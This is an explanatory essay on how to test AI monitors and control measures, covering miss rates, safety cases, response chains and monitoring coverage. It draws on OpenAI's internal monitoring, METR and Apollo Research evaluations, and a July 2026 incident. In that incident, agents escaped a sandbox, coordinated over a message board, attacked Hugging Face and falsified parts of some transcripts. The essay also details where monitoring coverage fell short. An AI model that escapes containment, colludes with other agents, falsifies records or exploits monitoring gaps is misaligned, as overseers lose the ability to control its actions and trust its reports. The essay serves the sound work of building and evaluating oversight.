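# Testing AI monitoring and control: how to show that safeguards catch the cases that matter

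## Why a safeguard has to be tested before it can be relied on

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to work through a task by taking actions, such as opening files, running commands and calling other systems, and reading the results. AI developers rely heavily on agents to write code and run experiments, often with access to systems where a mistake or sabotage would do serious damage. A safeguard is any measure meant to stop an AI system from causing harm. Two kinds matter most for agents. A monitor is a system, often itself an AI model, that reviews an agent's actions or reasoning and flags what looks dangerous. A control measure is a safeguard meant to work even if the AI is trying to cause harm. It is difficult to measure whether either kind works, because harmful cases are rare and a failure may leave no obvious trace.

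A programmer might ask a coding agent to fix a bug and then go to lunch. The agent reads the code, tries a few changes and runs the tests. The record of that run, including its messages, reasoning, actions and results, is called a transcript. A second model, the monitor, reads the transcript, looks for actions that the task gave no reason to take, such as copying a password or deleting a log, and passes anything suspicious to a person. As a control measure, the agent works inside a sandbox, an isolated computer with no internet connection, so it should be unable to send the company's code to a stranger even if it tries.

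AI monitors are the main oversight of the agents that developers run internally, according to *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (Jotautaitė, 2026), a paper from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. If that is right, a developer cannot know how well it is overseeing its agents unless it knows how good its monitor is.

### Four outcomes and three rates

A transcript is either harmful or harmless, and the monitor either flags it or lets it through. That leaves four possible outcomes.

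| | Monitor flags it | Monitor lets it through |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful transcript | Catch | Miss |
| Harmless transcript | False alarm | Correct pass |

The miss rate, or false negative rate, is the share of harmful cases that the monitor fails to flag. The false alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of harmless cases that it flags. The base rate is the share of all monitored cases that are harmful.

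A hypothetical example shows how the base rate, miss rate and false alarm rate interact. Suppose a company's agents produce a million transcripts a month and 20 of them are harmful, a base rate of one in 50,000. A monitor with a miss rate of 10% and a false alarm rate of 0.1% catches 18 of the 20. It also flags about 1,000 harmless transcripts, so less than 2% of the transcripts it flags are harmful. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of a monitor when harm is this rare, because a monitor that never flags anything would be right on 99.998% of transcripts, compared with 99.9% for this one, while catching none of the harmful ones.

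Some of the four outcomes are also harder to count than others. People review the flagged transcripts, so they can sort the catches from the false alarms. Nobody routinely reviews the other transcripts, about 999,000 of them, so a miss looks the same as a correct pass. Calculating a miss rate requires the total number of harmful cases, which nobody knows in real use.

### What a quiet monitor proves

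If a monitor reads everything a group of agents does for months and flags nothing, the agents may be behaving well, or the monitor may be missing their bad behavior. The lack of alerts alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

Suppose that agents make harmful attempts independently of one another, at an average of *r* a month, and that the monitor catches a share *c* of them. Ignoring false alarms, the number of catches in a month follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare and independent events, with an average of *r* × *c*. The probability of a month with no catches is e^(−*rc*).

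Suppose agents make an average of two attempts a month (again an illustrative figure). The probability that a monitor raises no alarms in a month is e^(−1.98), or 0.14, if it catches 99% of attempts, and e^(−0.4), or 0.67, if it catches only 20%. A month without alarms is therefore nearly five times as likely with the bad monitor as with the good one. With the good monitor, nearly all such months are ones in which no agent attempted anything, and those are uncommon. Someone who began by thinking the two monitors equally likely should be about 83% confident of having the bad one after one month without alarms. After three such months in a row, the odds in favour of the bad monitor pass 100 to one.

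If there are no attempts, both monitors stay silent with certainty and the month carries no information about either. So a developer that trusts its agents completely learns nothing about its monitor from a clean record, and a developer that suspects its agents should take the same record as a bad sign. On no assumption about the number of attempts does silence favour the monitor that catches more. (It may show that the monitor seldom raises false alarms, which is a different virtue.)

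OpenAI has published a record of this kind. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, reported in March that the company had monitored its internal coding agents for five months, covering tens of millions of runs. The monitor, which uses GPT-5.4 Thinking, reviewed each session within 30 minutes of its end and gave anything suspicious a category and a severity. No real conversation reached the highest severity, which is meant for things like coherent scheming, where a model covertly pursues its own aims. About 1,000 conversations reached moderate severity, many of them from staff deliberately provoking the system.

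The zero at the top is equally consistent with no agent having schemed and with some having schemed in ways the monitor could not recognise. OpenAI also had better evidence, because the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees separately reported. This at least checks the monitor against something other than itself, but employees report only what they notice, so it cannot reveal cases subtle enough that both they and the monitor missed them.

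By Tarre's account, OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure its monitor's miss rate on open-ended real traffic, and that doing so would take more targeted control evaluations and more red-teaming, in which people or models try to defeat a safeguard. The monitor had a perfect score on one test, in which an agent tries to sabotage changes to code, but OpenAI noted that this test was in several respects easier for the monitor than real deployment. So the miss rate on ordinary work remained unknown after tens of millions of transcripts, and more months of the same traffic would not have revealed it.

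Alarms are slightly better evidence that a safeguard works than silence is, but the evidence is still limited. In June 2026 the nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) assessed OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol and found, from its own observations and from incidents that OpenAI shared, that the model cheated on tasks and concealed misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured because the misbehaviour was fairly overt and OpenAI's monitoring had caught it, which suggested that the monitoring would also catch worse tendencies, such as systematic power-seeking. But METR said it might become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they could have learned to evade detection.

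The second half of that argument seems stronger than the first. Catching overt cheating shows that a monitor is switched on and can recognise overt cheating, but not that it would recognise a careful attempt to stay hidden. And if both many alarms and few alarms can be grounds for worry, the number of alarms does not settle the matter. Ten catches a month could mean ten attempts and a monitor that catches them all, or fifty attempts and a monitor that catches one in five. METR itself said that a traditional evaluation before release cannot establish whether models are merely getting better at evading the monitor, since that takes deep access to the developer's internal systems.

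Testers can measure a monitor's miss rate by running it on a known number of harmful transcripts. If it flags 150 out of 200, its miss rate on those transcripts is 25%, regardless of what agents do in real use.

### Monitors and control measures need the same estimate

Control measures have this problem too, even though a sandbox only has to contain an agent and does not have to recognise harm. A sandbox from which nobody has seen an agent escape is like a monitor that has raised no alarm. The sandbox may be sound, no agent may have seriously tried to escape, or one may have escaped without anyone noticing.

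For both kinds of safeguard, the harm that gets through is the number of attempts multiplied by the share the safeguard fails to stop. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, has the same structure. It sorts its evidence into means (what harmful actions agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed, given the safeguards). METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but lacked the means to make one highly robust. Monitors and control measures both enter the assessment under opportunity, as estimates of how often they would stop an attempt.

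For a monitor, the estimate has an extra step, because catching a harmful action does not by itself stop it. Someone has to read the flag, believe it and act in time. A monitor that reviews sessions after they end, as OpenAI's did in March, can limit the damage from a slow theft of data, but it cannot stop an agent from deleting a file in the first minute.

Developers also need such estimates to choose sensibly between safeguards. Suppose, for illustration, that a second monitor and a tighter sandbox cost the same, and a developer can afford only one. If the monitor would raise the share of attempts stopped from 80% to 85% and the sandbox would raise it to 95%, the sandbox is clearly the better choice. If nobody has measured either share, the developer is choosing on reputation. The lack of measurements would also undermine any safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough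 for a given use) that relied on the chosen safeguard.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026 agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test of 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Agents that were stuck looked for ways to cheat. They found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and then a route to the internet.

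The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, an organisation that studies AI control. They counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and about 1,300 transcripts, and they concentrated on 7 to 13 July. There was too much text to read themselves, so they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Their remit did not include how OpenAI detected the incident and responded to it, so the public depends largely on OpenAI for that information.

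OpenAI was slow to detect the July incident. Agents had first reached the internet by 26 May, during training runs. In its technical report, OpenAI dated the start of the July incident to 8 July, when agents regained that access after a repair, and the compromise of Hugging Face to between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed a security incident on 16 July, without knowing that OpenAI's agents were behind it. The alert that set off OpenAI's response came on 19 July, eleven days after agents regained internet access and eight days after the break-in began. OpenAI connected the two events on 20 July. The detection also involved some luck, because the alert came from agents' activity on OpenAI's own infrastructure, which had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face.

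There had been earlier signals. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet when it should not have. On 27 June a security tool flagged unusual network activity. Responders traced it to an evaluation run, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken over an internal service. They rebuilt it, and cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detection and response did not yet understand what the communication between agents meant.

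OpenAI published two documents on 26 August. In the technical report, it wrote that some early signals "could have" prompted an earlier response, and in the shorter account that, with hindsight, they "should have". *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reported that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. A month later, *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) relayed a *New York Times* report that two employees had told top executives months before the incident that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. The executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible.

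Both kinds of safeguard failed here. OpenAI's monitors of agents' reasoning were not running on these evaluations, so their miss rate made no difference. The sandbox was running, and OpenAI says it had tested and validated it beforehand, but the agents got past it by combining weaknesses that nobody had known about. Testing is not enough on its own, because a test covers only the kinds of attempt that the testers thought to include.

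OpenAI has also said that its current monitoring system would have caught the first relevant activity and alerted the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face, if it had been running. That may well be true, but it is a single case replayed after the fact, and OpenAI says that for its retrospective reviews it used hindsight to make its monitor better at finding these behaviours. The replay is some evidence that the monitor would recognise this incident, and much weaker evidence that it would recognise the next one. An alert also might not have stopped the activity, since responders received one on 27 June and let the run continue. Under OpenAI's new rules, responders to the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

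## Stating what the safeguard must catch, and how often

Before July 2026, OpenAI could truthfully have said that it monitored its internal coding agents and had tested its sandbox. Those statements would not have shown whether a cybersecurity evaluation was safe to run, because they didn't specify which agents and harms were covered or how many failures the company allowed for. A developer that wants to rely on a safeguard has to specify these things, and the usual tool for this is the safety case.

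### The parts of a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. The method is much older than AI agents. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) says the British nuclear industry formally introduced it in 1965. The car industry and healthcare have since adopted it.

Suppose a company worries that one of its coding agents might deliberately put a security flaw into software the company releases. A very short safety case, with invented figures, might look like this.

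| Part | Illustrative content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The safeguards will stop at least 95% of attempts to get a deliberate flaw into released software |
| Evidence | In a test, the monitor flagged 190 of 200 staged attempts |
| Argument | The staged attempts resemble what an agent would really try, a person reads every flag, and that person blocks the change before release |
| Assumptions | Agents cannot alter the records that the monitor reads |
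| Setting | Internal coding work in the company's main codebase, with the agents' present permissions |

The evidence shows that 190 of 200 attempts, or 95%, were flagged, but the claim is about how many are stopped. The argument therefore has to show that flagged attempts are stopped. If reviewers wrongly dismiss one flag in ten, the claim is false even though the test result is accurate.

Feakins and colleagues criticise some AI safety cases for leaving out the argument. One published framework they criticise rests its claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks directly on evidence, without explaining why the evidence is enough. Readers who see a test result without an argument may supply their own, often a generous one.

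An assumption can be true when someone writes the safety case and false six months later. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023), in *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a driverless car. Tests of its object-detection software support a claim about the car only if the test platform is sufficiently like the cars on the road, so a later change to the cars can undermine results that were sound at the time. They propose going through the safety case before the system enters service and looking for anything that could defeat each part of it. For each threat, the operator decides what to monitor, how to judge it and what result should trigger a response.

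For the coding agents, a change of model would be an obvious trigger. The 200 staged attempts reflect what testers thought the old model might do, and the new model may be better at hiding a flaw.

### Turning "the monitor works" into a claim that could fail

"The monitor works" is compatible with almost any result. If the monitor misses an attack, its owner can reply that nobody designed it for attacks of that kind, or that it usually does better. To rule out such replies in advance, a developer has to name the harm, the agent, the setting, the period and the rate of failure it will tolerate. For the coding agents, a full claim might be:

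> Over the next twelve months, coding agents that use model M, working in the company's main codebase with their current tools and permissions, will get a deliberate security flaw into released software no more than 0.01 times on average.

An average of 0.01 a year is about a 1% chance of a success in that year.

Because the claim says "into released software", the harm is complete only at release, and a flaw that someone removes the day before counts as stopped. Naming the model and its permissions keeps the company from applying the claim to a more capable agent, or to the same agent with more access. The period matters because a safeguard that stops a fixed share of attempts will let through about five times as many in five years as in one.

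In the July incident, the monitors were not running in the cybersecurity evaluations. Naming the setting would have made the most difference, because someone who had to write down "cybersecurity evaluations" would at least have had a reason to check whether the monitors were running there.

The developer also has to say what counts as one attempt. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. If that was a single attempt, one alert could have been enough to stop it. If it was 700 attempts, a safeguard that stopped 80% of them would still have let about 140 through. Either definition is defensible, but the developer has to use the same one for the claim and the test.

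Outside evaluators also need such claims. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators working inside a developer should try to verify or falsify the developer's safety claims. They can do this only if the developer has made claims that evidence could contradict.

### Rare harm and stopped attempts

The claim about model M is a rarity claim, meaning it sets a limit on how much harm will happen. A developer could instead claim that if such an agent tried to get a flaw into released software, the safeguards would stop it at least 99.5% of the time. This is a stopping claim, and it can be true whether the agent tries every day or never.

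A rarity claim can hold because the agent seldom attempts harm, because the safeguards nearly always stop it, or because of some combination of the two. Unless the safeguards are close to perfect, the developer must estimate how often the agent attempts harm, which is very hard. Suppose a company's agents carry out 12 million runs a year, and the company wants to show that they will make no more than two harmful attempts in that time, or one per six million runs. Establishing this rate by testing alone would take many millions of test runs, and the agents would have to behave in them just as they do in real use.

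Evidence about training can help. Feakins and colleagues point out that engineers call an aircraft safe because of decisions they made throughout its development to reduce the danger, not just because it didn't crash in tests. A developer could similarly argue that nothing in a model's training rewarded sabotage. The absence of such rewards makes attempts less likely, but it is hard to see how anyone could derive a figure like one in six million from it.

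To test a stopping claim, testers can stage, say, 200 acts of sabotage and count how many get through, without knowing whether a real agent would ever attempt sabotage. But the staged attempts have to be about as varied and skilful as the agent's own would be, and the test has to include both the monitor and the people who respond to its flags. A more capable agent may be harder to stop, so the developer has to repeat much of the work for each new model.

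Stopping claims seem more practical to support than rarity claims. Testing a stopping claim is expensive, but mostly because it takes skilled work, which a developer can pay for. A rarity claim requires a trustworthy estimate of how often a model will choose to misbehave, and nobody yet knows how to get one.

In practice developers may want both. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer must be able to make about subversion, by which it means a model's attempts to undermine the measures that align and control it or its successors:

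1. Training did not give the model an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong evaluations and red-teaming suggest that the model has no propensity for it.
3. No model ever attempted it during internal deployment.
4. The developer would detect subversive reasoning.

The first three claims concern how often models try, and the fourth is conditional, like a stopping claim. The third also depends on the fourth, because a monitor that raises no alerts is weak evidence unless it would have noticed an attempt. It would make sense to test the detection claim first.

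OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo Research assess four claims of this kind inside the company. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces OpenAI's wording of the fourth, which is that the reasoning behind subversion "would be detectable". This is weaker than Apollo Research's version, in which the developer would detect it. A model that writes its plans in plain English has detectable reasoning even if no monitor reads it. The difference may be only a matter of drafting, but it could matter because monitors can be switched off, as happened in July.

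### The chain from activity to response

Stopping an attempt with a monitor takes several steps, and all of them have to succeed:

1. A working monitor receives the activity.
2. The monitor flags the harm, and the flag reaches a person.
3. The reviewer judges the flag correctly.
4. The response comes in time.

In a 2025 safety case sketch by Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, Lindner, Griffin and colleagues similarly require that a developer can detect scheming, detect it fast enough, and prevent the harm or undo partial progress towards it.

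Each step has a success rate, which is the share of attempts that pass it out of those that passed the steps before. The share of attempts stopped is the product of the four rates. With illustrative rates of 99%, 95%, 90% and 95%, this is

0.99 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.804,

or about 80%. None of the four rates looks alarming by itself, yet one attempt in five succeeds. (The multiplication is exact only if each rate comes from cases that got through the earlier steps; rates that testers measured separately, on different cases, can give a misleading product.)

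A perfect monitor would raise the total only to 85%, because it would not fix unmonitored activity, reviewers' mistakes or slow responses. The table shows the total if one step were perfect and the other three stayed the same. It also lists what *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a study from the AI governance research centre GovAI, recommends that companies report about each step.

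| Step | Illustrative rate | Attempts stopped if this step were perfect | What GovAI recommends reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working monitor receives the activity | 99% | 81% | Share of model outputs that the company monitors, by type of deployment |
| The harm is flagged and reaches a person | 95% | 85% | Share of staged attacks that go to human review |
| The reviewer judges correctly | 90% | 89% | Share of reviewed attacks that reviewers escalate |
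| The response comes in time | 95% | 85% | Time between an attack and its detection |

With these figures, the company should spend its next month on the reviewers and leave the monitor alone. It could not know this from the monitor's miss rate, which is the figure developers tend to have. According to GovAI, Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag staged attacks but not how often those attacks reach a human reviewer, and later filters can discard a flagged transcript. The flagging rate is therefore an upper limit on the share of attacks that reach a person, and the public does not know how much lower the true share is.

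Whether a response comes in time depends on the harm as well as on the responders. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) cites an OpenAI report on an agent that reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI took another two and a half hours to stop the run. That is quick enough to catch a security flaw a week before release, but too slow to prevent a database from being deleted. A developer therefore needs a separate figure for this step for each kind of harm, even if the monitor, reviewers and procedure are the same. GovAI's measure stops at detection, and most of the delay in this case came afterwards.

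### How METR and Apollo Research divide the problem

Outside evaluators have begun to examine parts of this chain. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week exercise in which one person from METR and one from Redwood Research stress-tested OpenAI's internal monitoring. Their report to OpenAI concentrated on what fraction of the agents' computation the company monitored and whether agents could in principle disable or subvert the monitoring. They found a number of new vulnerabilities.

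Jotautaitė instead proposes six claims for an evaluator to test, beginning with these:

- **Coverage:** monitors are deployed across all internal deployment contexts.
- **Capability:** if a rogue deployment occurred inside the company, the monitors would detect it.
- **Trust:** the monitors are trusted.

METR's exercise aimed to monitor a certain fraction of computation, while Apollo Research's claim requires monitoring every context. A fraction can be used directly in the multiplication, and it lets a developer show progress from, say, 90% to 97%. But it can mislead if the unmonitored part is also the dangerous part. One experimental system with wide permissions might account for 1% of the computation and most of the risk. Apollo Research's claim avoids this problem because a single unmonitored context refutes it, though on its own it would treat a trivial gap and a disastrous one alike.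 An evaluator would do well to report the fraction with a list of what it leaves out.

The capability claim is conditional, so an evaluator can test it without knowing how often agents go rogue. But it doesn't specify a detection rate. "Would detect it" might mean every time or nine times in ten, so a developer and an evaluator could see the same 95% result and disagree about whether it supports the claim. The claim needs to state the required rate before anyone runs the test.

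The trust claim and METR's question about subversion both concern a monitor that appears to work but doesn't. METR's exercise covered what an agent might do to the monitoring from outside. The trust claim also covers the monitor itself, which matters because, as Jotautaitė notes, developers often build monitors from their own internal models. A monitor with the same hidden aims as the agent could understand a transcript and still let it pass.

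Neither point is easy to express as a percentage. Failed attempts to subvert the monitoring can't show that agents are unable to do it in principle, however many there are, because a single working method would prove that they can. The safety case has to include whether they can among its assumptions, and if that assumption is false, the success rates for the other steps mean little.

Jotautaitė's proposal deliberately leaves out containment, such as sandboxes and blocking, and covers whether the developer would notice an incident and disclose it appropriately. So a developer could satisfy an evaluator on detection and still respond too late. To claim that its safeguards stop attempts, the developer would need separate evidence about its response.

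### Deriving the required rate

How high the rate has to be depends on how often agents might try and how many successes the developer will accept. If agents make *N* attempts a year and the safeguards stop a share *s* of them, the average number of successes is *N* × (1 − *s*). To keep this at or below a tolerance *T*, the developer needs

*s* ≥ 1 − *T*/*N*.

With two attempts a year and a tolerance of 0.01 successes a year, the safeguards have to stop 99.5% of attempts (1 − 0.01/2). The chain that stops 80% would allow about 0.39 successes a year, or one every two and a half years, which is 39 times the tolerance.

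A requirement of 99.5% leaves very little room for error at each of the four steps. If the allowed failures are split equally, each step can fail in only about one in 800 cases. If the monitor never receives 1% of the attempts, the whole chain can stop at most 99%, so the developer misses the target even if the monitor is perfect.

Testers can still measure the share of attempts stopped without knowing how many attempts there will be, which was the attraction of a stopping claim. The developer needs that number only to decide what share is good enough. It can choose a deliberately pessimistic figure and publish it so that others can dispute it. Assuming 20 attempts a year would raise the requirement to 99.95%, while assuming one attempt every five years would lower it to 95%. A weaker safeguard can therefore be good enough, but only if there is good evidence that the model seldom misbehaves.

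The assumed number of attempts should also come with a trigger for revising it, as Hawkins and Ryan Conmy recommend. If attempts averaged two a year, the chance of catching six or more in one year would be less than 2%, so six catches would be a strong reason to raise both the estimate and the requirement. A year with no catches would not be a reason to lower either, because a bad monitor could produce the same result.

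A developer that does not trust any estimate of the number of attempts can instead commit to withdrawing an agent the first time the safeguards catch it. If attempts come one after another, and the safeguards stop each with the same probability *s*, the average number of successes before the first catch is at most (1 − *s*)/*s*, however often the agent tries. When *s* is 80%, this limit is 0.25 successes over the agent's whole period of use, and reducing it to 0.01 requires an *s* of about 99%.

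This result depends on attempts coming one at a time and on the developer doing what it promised. When 700 agents attack together, many may succeed before anyone reacts to the first alert.

### A stricter requirement for worse harms

Setting the tolerance means deciding how much risk is acceptable, which no test can determine. Feakins and colleagues describe setting an acceptable level of risk as an ordinary step in safety engineering, alongside identifying and assessing hazards. A single tolerance for everything an agent might do would be far too strict for small harms or far too lax for large ones.

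One simple method is to set the average yearly loss that the developer will accept from each kind of harm, then divide that loss by the cost of one successful attempt. This gives the average number of successes the developer will accept each year. The table uses an invented allowance of $10,000 a year and assumes two attempts a year at each kind of harm.

| Harm | Cost of one success | Tolerated successes a year | Share that safeguards must stop |
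|---|---|---|---|
| An agent wipes a week of test results | $20,000 | 0.5 | 75% |
| An agent gets a security flaw into released software | $1 million | 0.01 | 99.5% |
| An agent steals the company's most valuable model | $100 million | 0.0001 | 99.995% |

The chain that stops 80% of attempts is good enough for the first harm but far too weak for the other two. Even within one company, then, whether a monitor is good enough depends on the harm, and an average over all kinds of harm can hide a failure on the one that matters most. For example, a monitor that caught every wiped file but missed half the thefts might still have an excellent overall score.

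Dividing by cost probably gives too lenient a tolerance for the largest harms. It treats one loss of $100 million as equal to a hundred losses of $1 million, although a company might survive the hundred smaller losses but not the single large one. It also provides no sensible way to price deaths, or damage to people outside the company who never agreed to the risk. In such cases, a developer should set a lower tolerance than the division gives, and there is a good argument that the developer should not be the only one to set the tolerance for harms to outsiders.

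A requirement of 99.995% allows one failure in 20,000 attempts. A team probably could not stage that many realistic thefts, so a developer could not show by testing that the monitor meets the requirement, even if it does. The developer would have to reduce the danger in some other way. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) observes that the potential harm grows with an agent's access and with the stakes of its task. An agent that fixes bugs rarely needs read access to the files that contain the company's most valuable model. If the developer removes that access, the agent would have to break through a control measure as well as escape the monitor to steal the model, so the monitor would no longer have to meet the 99.995% requirement by itself.

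## Measuring how much activity is monitored

Monitoring coverage is the share of agent activity that reaches a working monitor. It is the first rate in the chain from activity to response, because a monitor can only catch what it receives. No monitor covered the agents' reasoning in the July cybersecurity evaluations, so *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) argues that the incident supports monitoring agents' reasoning and does not discredit monitoring in general.

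Coverage is the share of all agent activity that the monitor has read. The total activity is usually harder to measure than the amount read. A monitor normally logs what it reads, but a complete record of what all the agents did exists only if someone has arranged to keep one.

### Counting the activity

The measurement has four steps:

1. List every route by which agents run.
2. Count the activity on each route, from records that the monitor does not produce.
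3. Count what the monitor received, and how much of that it finished judging.
4. Explain the difference.

Anyone listing the routes will include the company's standard coding tool. They are more likely to forget training runs (in which a model may act as an agent many thousands of times while it learns), evaluations, research tools that one team built for itself, and agents on an engineer's own laptop. An earlier METR exercise at Anthropic found cloud jobs that weren't monitored, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026). Asking each team what it runs will miss whatever the teams have forgotten, so it seems safer to start from the records of what a model needs to run. It needs chips, access to its weights (the numbers that define it) and usually an account to charge, and the records of all three should lead to routes that nobody mentioned.

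Counts of total activity must come from a source independent of the monitor, because the monitor's log contains only what reached it. A company that divides the number of sessions its monitor judged by the number it received will get a figure near 100% even if half its agents are unmonitored.

The agents' transcripts are not a safe substitute. When METR investigated the July incident, it found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. These falsifications were all small in scale, but as Henry notes, METR could not rule out better attempts that it had missed. Rein recommends treating transcripts as untrusted input, and treating the systems that record and display them as critical to security. The records of the servers that run the models are probably the best source for counting activity, provided agents have no permission to change them.

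A company can overstate its monitoring coverage without meaning to if its logs are missing actions. If agents take 100 actions, the log holds 90 and the monitor judges those 90, the company will calculate a coverage of 100% when the true figure is 90%. *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (Solozobov, 2026) cites work by Nian and colleagues, who observe that agents' logs are often partial or absent and that retries, approvals and handoffs between agents often leave little trace. They propose measuring whether the relevant actions are recorded, and whether each record has enough detail for someone to reconstruct the action.

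Measured coverage also depends on whether a company counts sessions or actions. Suppose that 99 short sessions contain ten actions each, one long session contains 1,000, and the monitor covers every session except the long one. It has covered 99% of sessions but just under half of the actions. Sessions are easy to count, but a long session gives an agent more opportunity to do harm, so a company that reports only sessions should at least check whether the unmonitored sessions are unusually long.

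The table shows what the counts might look like for one month at an imaginary company.

| Route | Sessions in server records | Intended for the monitor | Received by the monitor | Judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard coding tool | 800,000 | 796,000 | 740,000 | 738,000 |
| Training runs | 100,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 19,900 |
| Evaluations | 50,000 | 50,000 | 49,900 | 49,800 |
| Research tools | 50,000 | 30,000 | 29,900 | 29,800 |
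| **Total** | **1,000,000** | **896,000** | **839,800** | **837,500** |

This company's monitoring coverage is 83.8%, but someone there could also truthfully report that the monitor judged 99.7% of the sessions it received, or that monitoring extends to 89.6% of sessions.

The 162,500 sessions went unmonitored for three reasons, each of which needs a different remedy. The company never intended to monitor 104,000 of them, mostly in training runs. Whether that was a decision or an oversight, a manager can now reconsider it. Another 56,200 should have reached the monitor but didn't. Nearly all of these came from the standard coding tool, which suggests a fault that an engineer can look for. The last 2,300 reached the monitor but never got a verdict, perhaps because it crashed or ran out of time. A company that knew only the total might have bought more computing power for the monitor, which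 would have helped only with the last 2,300.

### METR's estimates at OpenAI

The most detailed public figures for a real company come from the three-week exercise at OpenAI in July and August 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026), Rein and Kaufman looked at internal agents' traffic through the Responses API, which programs use to call OpenAI's models, and counted only models no weaker than GPT-5.5. They estimated that roughly 75% to 94% of this traffic was eligible for monitoring. For the part of the traffic that came from internal Codex agents, which are OpenAI's coding agents, the estimate was 99.2%.

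"Eligible" means OpenAI intended the traffic to reach a monitor, so these figures correspond to the second column of numbers in the table above. Errors, bugs or load shedding (dropping requests when a system is too busy) could still keep eligible traffic from reaching the monitor.

The two estimates imply that coverage was much lower for agents outside Codex than for those inside it. If, for illustration, Codex agents produced half of this traffic, only about 51% to 89% of the other half was eligible. A reader who saw only the 99.2% figure would greatly overestimate coverage across OpenAI's agents as a whole.

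METR also estimated that on the order of 10% of eligible Codex traffic probably went unmonitored between May and July, because the monitor skipped one kind of event. METR considered this figure substantially uncertain, since nobody had logged the data needed to calculate it. OpenAI's staff had found the problem before the exercise and fixed it during the exercise. Information shown to METR suggested that the monitor returned errors on less than 0.2% of requests, and the monitor saw everything the agents saw, with a few minor exceptions.

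A rough figure for the Codex traffic that the monitor actually judged comes from multiplying these rates:

0.992 × 0.90 × 0.998 = 0.891,

or about 89%. The multiplication assumes that the error rate for Codex was the same as the overall rate, and the 10% is itself only an order of magnitude, so the true figure could easily be several points higher or lower. But the share that OpenAI did not intend to monitor was under 1%, and the share that went unmonitored was probably more than ten times as large. Nearly all of the shortfall came from one fault, which no list of intended coverage would have revealed.

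All of these percentages exclude some activity. METR left OpenAI's internal research inference service, which also runs agents, out of the estimate because it could not establish the service's size. If, for illustration, the service carried as much traffic as the class METR measured, the eligible share of the two together could be anywhere from about 38%, if none of the service's traffic was eligible, to 97%, if all of it was. Reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error, were not covered when the exercise began, although METR was told that some had been monitored between March and June.

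*Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026) gives the 75% to 94% as a share of agent traffic from OpenAI's strongest models, but omits the restriction to one interface. The estimate therefore appears to cover all of that traffic, even though a large unknown remains outside that interface.

OpenAI has since said that it patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, according to Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* (2026). It also told METR that it had significantly changed the system's intended coverage. METR wrote, "We have not evaluated these claims." Even if OpenAI's account is entirely accurate, a change in intended coverage raises the eligible share, but not necessarily the judged share. The fault in the Codex monitoring showed that the judged share can be much lower.

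### OpenAI's March figure

In March, OpenAI said that less than 0.1% of traffic fell outside its monitoring coverage, mostly in custom or local setups, according to IT Brief UK. That figure and METR's estimates from a few months later describe different things, though METR's look far worse.

| Figure | Share of what | Date | What happened to that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.1% (OpenAI) | Internal coding traffic | March 2026 | Outside monitoring coverage |
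| 6% to 25% (METR) | Internal Responses API agent traffic, from models at least as strong as GPT-5.5 | On or before 21 July 2026 | Not eligible for monitoring |
| 0.8% (METR) | The part of that traffic from internal Codex agents | On or before 21 July 2026 | Not eligible for monitoring |
| About 10% (METR) | Eligible internal Codex traffic | May to July 2026 | Probably unmonitored |

OpenAI's March figure covers coding agents, whereas METR's widest estimate covers every kind of agent that used the interface. The 0.8% for Codex is the closest match to OpenAI's figure, and it is at least eight times as large. The dates may explain some of the difference. OpenAI's monitor in March ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking, and METR counted only models at least as strong as GPT-5.5, so the two figures may cover few of the same agents. New models tend to bring new tools, and someone has to connect each new tool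 to the monitor.

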